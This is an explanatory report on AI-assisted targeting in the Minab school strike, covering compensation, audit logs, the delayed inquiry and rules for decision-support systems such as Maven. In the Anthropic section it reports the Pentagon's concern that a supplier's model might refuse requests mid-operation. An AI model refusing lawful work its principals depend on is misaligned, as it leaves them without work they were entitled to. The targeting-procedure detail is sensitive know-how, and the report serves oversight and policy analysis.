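Finley (2026), in *US strikes targeting Houthis killed 153 civilians in Yemen last year*, reports that the Pentagon ruled out condolence payments for the Yemen strikes without explaining why. The Pentagon said in its review that the law doesn't require such payments and that making them isn't an admission of wrongdoing. Cost is an unlikely explanation, because a December 2019 law let the Pentagon spend up to $3 million a year on such payments, enough for about $7,600 for each of the 396 people killed or injured.

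### War torts

Rebecca Crootof, a law professor at the University of Richmond, has proposed legally requiring states to pay for civilian harm. In 2016 Crootof focused on autonomous weapons that might destroy a village without anyone intending it. *War Torts* (2022) extends the idea to civilian harm in armed conflict generally. A state would have to pay for harm its forces caused even if the attack was lawful and no individual was at fault.

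Crootof draws on tort law, the part of domestic law that makes people compensate those they harm. In many countries, a company that blasts rock with explosives must pay for a neighbour's cracked wall even if it was careful, because it chose to do something dangerous and profited from it. Crootof applies the same reasoning to war.

For AI-assisted strikes, the main attraction of Crootof's rule is that claimants would have to prove much less. Today a family from Minab would need to show which checks the military failed to make, and the evidence for that is secret. Under Crootof's rule, they would need to show that an American missile killed a civilian, and they would need a reliable list of the dead, which exists. Crust News gives the Minab prosecutor's final count as 156, including an unborn child, almost the same as the 157 people Airwars identified.

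Compensation could also change how carefully an army checks its targets, if the amounts were large enough. Suppose an extra check costs $500 per target, and checking 1,000 targets prevents one mistaken strike that would have killed ten people. The checks cost $500,000. If the state has to pay $150,000 for each death, the checks save it $1.5 million in compensation and are worth doing on financial grounds alone. At the Kunduz rate of $6,000 per death, they save only $60,000, which is less than they cost.

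The main objection is that such a system would put a price on killing civilians. A rich state could treat the payments as an ordinary expense and carry on. Even at the higher rate paid for Flight 655 deaths, compensation for the 157 deaths at Minab would cost about $47 million, less than 0.01% of the Pentagon's annual budget. Paying for lawful and unlawful deaths alike might also make the unlawful ones look less serious.

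Crootof answers that war torts would exist alongside war crimes, just as one court can order a dangerous driver to pay damages and another can send the driver to prison. That answers the second half of the objection, as long as a payment never closes a criminal investigation. The first half is harder to answer, because at realistic rates the money would matter a great deal to the families but little to the Pentagon. The proposal is therefore more convincing as a way to compensate people than as a deterrent. States would also have to agree to war torts, and those that carry out the most air strikes have the least reason to.

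### The Pentagon's count for 2025

Compensation depends on someone accepting that a civilian died. CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026) reports the official American total for 2025. All 153 civilians died in three strikes on Yemen that April, during the campaign against the Houthis, the armed group that controls the capital. According to Finley, the strike on the port of Ras Isa killed 80 and injured 171, so the other two killed 73 and injured 72.

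The Pentagon counted a civilian death only if it was "more likely than not" to have occurred. That test is sensible for a single case but can give a misleading total. Suppose 20 strikes each had a 40% chance of having killed ten civilians. The best estimate of the total is 80 deaths, but the official count would be zero. The Pentagon relied on intelligence, imagery and published reports, which may be too little evidence for a doubtful case to meet the test when nobody has interviewed the survivors.

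The count also depends on who is classed as a civilian. It leaves out everyone killed in the strikes on alleged drug-smuggling boats in the Caribbean and the Pacific. Those strikes had killed at least 211 people by June 2026, according to ABC News' *Senators seek to block Hegseth travel funds until Pentagon releases report* (2026), though some of those deaths were in 2026 and wouldn't belong in the 2025 total anyway. The count also leaves out anyone the military insists was a combatant, including the men in the van at Barisha.

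The Pentagon attributes all 153 civilian deaths in its 2025 total to strikes in Yemen and none to its strikes in Somalia, where Africa Command stopped publishing casualty assessments that year. The deaths at Minab will be counted in the 2026 total. Airwars found that American assessments of civilian harm haven't examined the technology behind a target, so the total can't be used to tell how many of the 153 deaths followed a software recommendation.

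### Records an investigator would need

The Fourth Geneva Convention, which the United States, Israel and Iran have joined, requires states to search for people suspected of its gravest violations and to suppress other violations. Customary law requires them to investigate possible war crimes by their own forces. The duty is less precise for a strike that looks like an honest mistake. Guidelines that the ICRC and the Geneva Academy published in 2019 recommend an administrative investigation when there is no sign of a crime. In practice, an army can't tell whether a strike was an honest mistake or a possible crime until it has examined the evidence.

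With an AI-assisted strike, much of that evidence disappears unless the software stores it at the time.

| Record | What it would establish |
|---|---|
| The data used, with the source and date of each item | Whether the error was in the records before the software used them |
| The software and model version, settings and instructions | Whether investigators can reproduce the output |
| The score or rank, the threshold and the target's earlier history | Whether the software proposed the target or sorted an existing list |
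| The screen each reviewer saw, including warnings | Whether the reviewer could have noticed the problem |
| The time spent, and which original sources the reviewer opened | Whether anyone made an independent check |
| Approvals, changes and dismissed warnings, with names | Who knew of a risk and accepted it |
| The casualty estimate and the last look at the target | What harm the commander expected |

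With the first three records, investigators could run the same version of the software on the same data, then change one thing. If they replaced "naval facility" with "school" and the site dropped off the list, the database entry would explain the recommendation. If the site stayed near the top, the software would have a second fault. Language models make this harder because they can answer the same question differently each time. If a summary mentions an analyst's doubt in 70 of 100 reruns, investigators still don't know whether the officer saw that doubt, so the military also has to save the original summary.

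A file may stay open for ten minutes while the reviewer answers the telephone, so a long review time doesn't by itself show that the reviewer checked its contents. It is much better evidence of a check if the reviewer opened a new satellite image and the original intelligence report during that time. A review time of 20 seconds is good evidence that there was no check.

The New Arab reported that commanders ignored repeated alerts about old intelligence. The log of those alerts may be the most important record in the Minab case. Investigators could use it to find out whether one of the alerts concerned the school's file, who dismissed it and how many others that person dismissed the same day. If someone dismissed 400 alerts in a shift, they were probably following a policy, and investigators should ask who set it.

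EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) says that, according to Bloomberg's investigation, Maven included the school site among those it recommended for attack on the first day. That account rests on unnamed officials and doesn't establish whether planners had already listed the site themselves, which the ranking history could settle. The retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision, but this was an opinion rather than a finding.

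Armed forces could store the logs with little difficulty. At 100 megabytes per target, the files on 13,000 targets would take up 1.3 terabytes, which fits on an ordinary portable drive. Secrecy is a stronger objection, since an enemy who obtained the logs could learn how to fool the system, but investigators with security clearance could use them without anyone publishing them. Central Command said it had no way of knowing even whether AI had been involved in the strike that killed the student Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi.

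### The Minab inquiry

The United States opened a formal investigation of the school strike in March. NPR reported that it would include interviews with everyone from the planners and commanders to those who carried out the strike. The Pentagon assigned the investigation to a general from outside Central Command, whom it has not named. Choosing an outsider was reasonable, but the public cannot easily judge the independence of an unnamed investigator.

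The general submitted findings in April to Central Command, which had planned the attack. Lawmakers say the command has held the report since then, according to a CNN story carried by Egypt Independent. An official told CNN that the command needed to examine the failures further because they went back years and involved several layers of possible mistakes. The history of the database entry supports that explanation, but it explains a delay of some weeks better than one of more than seven months, and the command could have published an interim account.

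The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* relays CNN's report that Central Command also "locked down" the interviews inside the military, letting only a few officers see them. Commanders who were still ordering strikes on Iran were among those who most needed to know what had gone wrong, because they might have used the same kind of old record.

CNN's sources disagree about why nobody ordered the full intelligence review that normally follows a major strike. One explanation, reported by KEYT, is that the inquiry had to be independent of every agency with a role in the attack. This makes sense, because the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) usually carries out the review and also maintained the false entry. But one source said the Pentagon wanted to avoid a repeat of June 2025, when a DIA review of strikes on Iran's nuclear sites contradicted Trump's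 claim that they had "obliterated" the programme. The agency's director later lost his job. Both explanations could be true. Specialists from another agency could have done the analysis, so that the DIA didn't have to judge its own mistake.

In March, six Democratic senators demanded an explanation. In June, senators from both parties put a provision in the annual defence bill that would bar Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's office from spending more than 25% of its travel money until he handed over the unredacted investigations of Minab and of the Yemen strikes, with all relevant supporting documents. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) describes a letter of 13 July in which more than two dozen Democratic senators gave the administration a week to disclose the findings and asked for an unclassified version, a briefing and a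 plan to prevent another such strike. The Pentagon replied that the investigation was ongoing.

The June provision would probably produce more evidence about AI than the July letter, because "all relevant supporting documents" should include the target file and the record of warnings. An unclassified summary can include a finding of "overreliance on AI" without any logs to support it. The public might never see the supporting documents, but congressional staff with clearance could check the summary against them.

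In October, Representative Jason Crow asked Hegseth for a publication date by the 26th. The officials who spoke to Bloomberg said the Pentagon had already decided to wait until after the November elections, and EconoTimes found no announced date as of 23 October. The State Department has dismissed the UN mission's report on the strike as not credible.

The elections have passed and the report is apparently still unpublished. Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, reported on 9 December that the draft defence bill would require Hegseth to send Congress the findings on the school and a report on an Iranian drone attack that killed six American soldiers in Kuwait (*美国会借预算案追责，要求五角大楼就美军空袭伊朗学校一事提交报告*, 2026). If the bill passes with that provision, Congress will have a legal right to findings that Central Command first received in April.

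### Palantir and the data in Maven

Palantir says it isn't responsible for identifying deficiencies in the underlying intelligence. That is fair when it comes to the false entry itself, because the DIA owned the database and an outside company shouldn't decide which buildings in Iran are naval facilities.

Palantir has more to answer for in how its software treats the entries. Somebody decided whether Maven would show the age of a record, make a seven-year-old image look different from yesterday's, and compare entries with other sources. If the Pentagon specified all of this, it bears most of the responsibility. If Palantir chose the design, or knew that staff expected Maven to catch outdated intelligence when it couldn't, the disclaimer covers much less. The contract and training materials would show which is true.

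An American court would probably never reach that question. In 1988 the Supreme Court held that a military contractor isn't liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the product met them and the contractor warned of dangers it knew about and the government didn't. Palantir might not meet the last condition, but another rule may protect it completely. Families of the passengers on Flight 655 sued the government and the companies that had built the Vincennes' combat system. In 1992 a federal appeals court dismissed the claims against both because the deaths resulted from combat, without deciding whether the system was badly designed.

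### Whether Anthropic may set limits

Anthropic sought assurances that the Pentagon wouldn't use its product, Claude, for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions and designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that could endanger military systems.

The government argues that elected officials and commanders, who answer to the public and the law, should decide which lawful operations to carry out. A supplier with a veto could change its mind during a war, and the Pentagon's research chief worried that a model might refuse a request while troops depended on it. Anthropic argues that the designation punished it for its speech. Companies can normally decline to sell a product for a particular use, and a government that dislikes the terms can buy from another supplier. That is a strong argument against the designation,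 but it doesn't address the risk of a refusal during an operation, which the two sides would have to settle in the contract.

Courts have split on whether the government may label Anthropic a supply chain risk. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld a parallel designation under a different law by two votes to one, accepting that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. On 13 October the company asked the full court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The ruling still stood in mid-November, the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reported in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). Neither case decides who is responsible when a model contributes to a wrongful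 strike.

Anthropic's two limits, on surveillance of Americans and on autonomous weapons, wouldn't have prevented the attack on Minab, because the school was outside the United States and a person using Maven made the decision to strike. A supplier that wanted to protect civilians from this kind of error would have to negotiate more mundane terms, such as a requirement that its model never describe a site without giving the date someone last verified what it was.

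## Rules and proposals for adequate review

Contracts with suppliers could improve what reviewers see, but the quality of a review depends mostly on rules that armed forces write for themselves or accept by treaty. The law of war already requires attackers to verify their targets, though it sets no minimum time for a review and no maximum age for the records used. Rules on military AI could set these limits. So far, the binding ones mostly concern weapons that attack on their own, and the guidance for systems that only give advice is voluntary.

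### Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09. Its current text, the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), binds every organisation in the department. The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic's *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed* points out that the directive doesn't bind the CIA, which has also used armed drones. The directive requires developers to design weapons that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Arms Control Association notes that it doesn't define this phrase.

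Engineers must also test a weapon in realistic conditions and watch for changes in its design or surroundings that require new tests. The relevant staff must be able to audit and explain the weapon's data sources. Three senior officials must approve a new autonomous weapon before development and again before deployment, with exceptions mainly for defensive systems.

Maven very probably falls outside these rules, because the directive excludes systems "that are not weapon systems". The directive covers software that points out a truck to the operator of an armed drone if it is built into the drone, but not if it runs on an analyst's computer at headquarters.

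Extending the directive to Maven would help with testing and data, but it might not have prevented the Minab strike. The directive is meant to reduce "unintended engagements", meaning the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators didn't intend to target. The planners of the Minab strike presumably didn't intend to hit a school, so the definition could be stretched to cover it. But the required tests mostly check whether a weapon does what its operator wants, and in the Minab strike the operator's information was wrong.

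Congress may close part of the gap by extending the Pentagon's AI policy to systems like Maven. Brian Hudson writes in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) that the House Armed Services Committee's defence bill for 2027 would extend the policy to systems that materially influence target development, the choice of weapon or recommendations to attack.

### The 2022 civilian-harm plan

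After the August 2021 drone strike in Kabul, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin adopted an action plan on civilian harm, and the Pentagon wrote it into a department instruction. The plan covered military operations in general, so it applied whether or not software had recommended the target.

According to ProPublica, about 200 people worked on it. Before an attack, they were supposed to map where civilians were and update the no-strike list. After a report of civilian deaths, they had to find out what went wrong and work the lessons into training. Admiral Frank Bradley, who then led the Joint Special Operations Command, ordered reviews of errant strikes and changed procedures as a result.

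Hegseth's staff cuts in 2025 ended most of this. Zhang (2026), in *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI*, cites The Intercept's report that the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence shrank from 40 people to nine that year, and that the Pentagon stopped developing a database of incidents. The remaining staff aren't allowed to investigate Minab. Central Command later refilled "a handful" of posts for the Iran campaign.

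The Pentagon can't formally close the center without Congress's approval, but Wes Bryant, who used to work there, says it has no mission, mandate or budget.

Former staff believe the programme could have made a difference in Iran. This is plausible because updating the no-strike list was part of their job and the school had appeared on maps since at least 2013. But the list was already out of date when Bryant worked there, so the programme hadn't fixed this before the cuts.

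### The Red Cross recommendations

The ICRC's *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence* of April 2025 includes 16 recommendations specifically for decision support systems. They aren't binding, but some restate what the ICRC considers existing legal duties. Users, for example, must compare the software's output with all other reasonably available intelligence and never base a legal judgement on the output alone.

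Several recommendations concern what the reviewer sees. The screen should show how old the data are and how much weight the software gave them, and let users challenge the result without overwhelming them with information. Developers should tell users the limits of their tests, including whether they tested the system only in simulations. The ICRC also recommends "tactical patience", deliberately slowing down at certain points to leave time for thought. If a system proves unreliable, the armed force should suspend it until it has been modified, retested and reviewed.

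The recommendations contain no figures, so an army could pause for two minutes and claim to have shown tactical patience. Some vagueness is reasonable, because the same text has to cover both an ambush and a campaign planned over months. But an outsider would struggle to show that an army had failed to follow the recommendations.

### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 parties decide by consensus. In August 2026, the heads of the UN and the ICRC renewed their call for binding rules "with even greater urgency", according to ABC News' *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules*. The ICRC considered the experts' existing draft strong enough for treaty negotiations to start.

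The convention's review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November without authorising those negotiations. According to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), opposition from major military powers, including the United States and Russia, prevented agreement. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law already covers these weapons. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one.

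The conference instead gave a group of government experts 2027 and 2028 to draft an international instrument. States will decide afterwards whether it should be binding, so a binding rule is unlikely before 2029. Switzerland, whose ambassador presided, called the outcome a "significant step forward", while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate.

Even a strict treaty probably wouldn't cover Maven, because a person approves its recommendations. But if states agreed on what "meaningful human control" requires, critics could ask whether a 20-second approval of a software recommendation meets that standard.

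The UN General Assembly's separate discussion of military AI does include advisory systems. It has produced a non-binding report by the Secretary-General summarising governments' views.

| Rule or proposal | Does it bind? | Does it cover a system that only recommends? |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to verify targets | Yes, under customary law | Yes, it applies to every attack |
| Directive 3000.09 | Yes, within the Pentagon | No, unless the system is part of a weapon |
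| 2022 civilian-harm plan | As internal policy, with most of its staff gone | Yes, it applies to operations generally |
| House committee's 2027 defence bill | Only if it becomes law | Yes |
| ICRC recommendations | No | Yes, the ICRC wrote them for such systems |
| Talks on autonomous weapons | Not yet, and perhaps never | No |
| General Assembly discussion | No | Yes |

### What Central Command changed after Minab

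The most concrete changes have come from the command that planned the Minab strike. The Yeshiva World's *Targeting Overhaul* (2026), which summarises Bloomberg's reporting, describes dozens of changes that Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have made to Maven. The software can now re-examine the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts decide whether a building is military or civilian. Staff also use more public information and have stricter procedures for refreshing planned targets before a strike.

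These changes address the reported failure, since some staff had expected Maven to make such a check when it couldn't. But Maven still can't correct the military's official databases. If it detects that a barracks has become a clinic, a person has to enter the change. Otherwise the discovery will stay in one program while the official record remains wrong, as happened with the analyst's note about the school in 2019.

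The number of errors the new function catches will depend on the evidence it has. In the earlier example, 30 of 1,000 targets rest on false database entries. Assume the function detects 70% of these when it has recent, independent evidence about the site, and none when it has only the old record. It would then catch about 17 false entries if such evidence exists for 80% of the sites, but only about four if it exists for 20%. In the second case, raising the detection rate from 70% to 90% would catch only about one more, so taking new pictures of more sites would help far more than improving the software.

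The ICRC warns that when several systems contribute to one decision, an error in one can cascade through the whole process. Buying the second program from another company wouldn't prevent this if both programs read the same database.

The function could also make reviewers less careful. The example included 20 other targets with mistakes visible in the file, such as coordinates that didn't match the photograph, and a human review caught 80% of them. If reviewers who see no alert relax and catch only 40%, eight more mistakes get through, twice as many as the four false entries the function catches when new evidence is scarce. Software can easily check coordinates too, but reviewers may then relax about something else that it doesn't check. It would be safer for the screen to list what the software compared and what it had no recent evidence about.

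### Checks that use new evidence

An automatic comparison with maps of schools and hospitals would probably have caught the error at Minab. It costs little, takes seconds and doesn't depend on a reviewer becoming suspicious. But if a school is missing from the map, the comparison gives the same result as it would for an empty field. Suppose 12 of the 30 false entries are schools, clinics or mosques, and the map shows 80% of such places. The comparison would find about ten of the 12. It would miss the other 18 entries if they are ordinary homes and shops, or a warehouse where displaced families arrived last week.

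If a target matches a civilian site on a public map, approval should stop until a person has looked at other evidence. The match shouldn't automatically remove the target, because an enemy could list an ammunition store as a kindergarten.

A second reviewer can find mistakes that maps don't reveal if the reviewer gets different evidence and sees it before the database label. An analyst who receives a new photograph and the question "What is this building?" is more likely to notice a playground than one who receives a file headed "naval facility". But a second review also produces false alarms. If the reviewer catches half of the 30 false entries and wrongly objects to 10% of the 950 sound targets, only 15 of the 110 objections will be right. Officers may soon get used to overruling them, so someone has to settle each dispute by getting more evidence rather than by deferring to rank.

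With an expiry date, a target would drop off the list until somebody rechecked it or a named officer took responsibility for an exception, even if nobody had doubts about it. A warning doesn't stop a strike, and CNN reported that commanders bypassed warnings about old intelligence.

Rechecking site records before they expire is manageable. If a command keeps 20,000 fixed sites on file and each record expires after 180 days, analysts have to recheck about 111 a day. At 20 minutes each, that is 37 hours of work a day, or about five analysts working eight-hour shifts.

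A record's date has to reflect the age of its evidence. If any edit updates the date, correcting a spelling mistake will make a seven-year-old photograph look current. An analyst can also renew a record without looking closely, and several reviewers had already examined the Minab building without correcting its entry. A recheck should therefore require a recent image and a written answer about the building's present use. Even then, a family can move in the day after a recheck, so an expiry date can't replace a final check before the attack.

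### Minimum times, displayed doubt and refusals to recommend

A minimum review time would mostly work by limiting the number of attacks. Ten teams working around the clock could review 480 targets a day at 30 minutes each, compared with 1,000 at 14.4 minutes. If the extra minutes don't help reviewers catch more errors, the share of wrong targets stays the same, and the other 520 wait until the next day. A reviewer can spend the full 30 minutes rereading a false entry. The rule would be more useful if it required particular steps, such as opening the original intelligence report and a recent image, with the minimum time serving only to discourage rushing.

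Showing reviewers a system's uncertainty helps only if the figure matches how often the system is right. An overconfident system, like the Air Force's experimental one, can mislead reviewers more than a system that gives no figure. To test such figures, an army can collect 100 cases marked "90%" and see whether about 90 prove correct. This test is hard to run when damage assessments don't establish who died.

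At Minab, software could have reported with 99% confidence that the database listed the building as a naval facility, but that score would not have shown whether the listing was accurate. The reviewer would have learned more from a notice that the last image was seven years old and that no one had checked for civilian use.

Designers could make the software withhold a recommendation when its sources conflict or its evidence is old. Suppose it evaluates 1,000 possible targets, 50 of which are wrong, and withholds 150, including 30 of the wrong ones. About 2.4% of the remaining 850 are wrong, compared with 5% of the original 1,000. Reviewers can also concentrate on the 150 withheld targets, 20% of which are wrong.

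Language models can't be trusted to do this by themselves, since those in *WARBENCH* tended to pick one of two conflicting reports and ignore the other. A simple rule outside the model, such as refusing any site with no image from the past 180 days, would be easier to test. The main risks are that reviewers will treat the 850 as already checked, although 20 of them are wrong, and that commanders who need more targets will loosen the rule. Israeli officers reportedly lowered the threshold for Lavender in much the same way.

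### Audit logs and a compulsory pause

An army can use an audit log to find out whether its other review measures work, although the log doesn't prevent mistakes as they happen. In an exercise, trainers could slip 20 files with known errors into the queue and use the log to see which ones reviewers rejected and what they opened before deciding. If reviewers rejected 12, the estimated catch rate would be 60%, but with so few files the true rate could plausibly be from 36% to 81%. A few hundred such files would give a much more precise estimate.

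Hudson wants Congress to require the military to pause its use of a system in comparable missions after credible evidence of grave civilian harm. An independent team would review the data and approvals, and the government would publicly explain the system's role in the harm. The idea comes from software companies that stop releasing new versions once failures pass an agreed limit. The ICRC also recommends suspending unreliable systems, but its recommendation has no automatic trigger and doesn't require a public explanation.

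A pause after a mistaken strike might prevent others with the same cause. The school was hit on the first day of the war, and by early March the military's initial inquiry pointed to an American missile. At the campaign's average pace, roughly 10,000 of the 13,000 targets remained a week after the strike. If other buildings had similarly old entries, rechecking those entries then could have saved the people inside.

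Deciding what to pause is harder. Maven supported almost all American strikes in Iran, according to Hudson, so suspending it could have halted most of the campaign, or staff might have gone back to older tools that used the same false records and had fewer checks. A better rule would suspend attacks that share the suspected fault, such as those on fixed sites with old records, and let attacks on missile launchers continue.

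Somebody also has to decide when the evidence is credible. Bryant told ProPublica that the first response of every command is "No, we didn't kill civilians", so a command that judges its own strikes may never start the pause. If any outside report were enough, an enemy could stop a campaign with a false claim. A small panel outside the command, with access to the strike records and a deadline of a few days, would reduce both problems. The threat of a pause might also make commanders check more carefully before a strike, since losing a week of operations would matter more to them than paying compensation at the Kunduz rates.

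### When delay costs lives

Critics of the civilian-harm plan argued that the law of war and targeting procedures already protect civilians, and that more oversight "could have a chilling effect" on commanders who need to adapt quickly. A launcher's crew may fire at a city while staff recheck the target. Soldiers under attack may die waiting for an air strike. A slower campaign could also mean a longer war, with more deaths on both sides, though this can't be tested by fighting the same war at a different speed.

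This argument is much stronger for some targets than for others. In the table, a two-hour check finds every wrong target, and each mistaken strike would have killed ten civilians. Ten of the launchers fire during the delay, and each kills two people.

| | 100 suspected missile launchers | 100 fixed buildings with old records |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong targets found | 1 | 3 |
| Civilian lives saved by the check | 10 | 30 |
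| Lives lost to launches during the delay | 20 | 0 |

With these invented figures, the check results in ten more deaths on balance for the launchers and 30 fewer for the buildings. It would therefore be a mistake to set a single minimum time for checking every target, or to use the urgency of the launchers to justify rushing checks on the buildings.

Mistaken strikes also set back the attacker's military effort. A missile that hits a school can't be used on a real target, and the deaths may turn people against the attacker. Retired General Stanley McChrystal, who commanded American forces in Afghanistan, estimated that every innocent person killed creates at least ten new enemies. His estimate is only a rule of thumb, but it comes from a commander who had every reason to care about speed.

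Much of the checking can be done before speed matters. Former staff told ProPublica that under the civilian-harm plan, advisers would have started mapping Iran's civilian sites and updating the no-strike list months before the war, probably as soon as the Pentagon received orders to plan a campaign. At that stage, spending another day checking a building in Minab would not have delayed the campaign.
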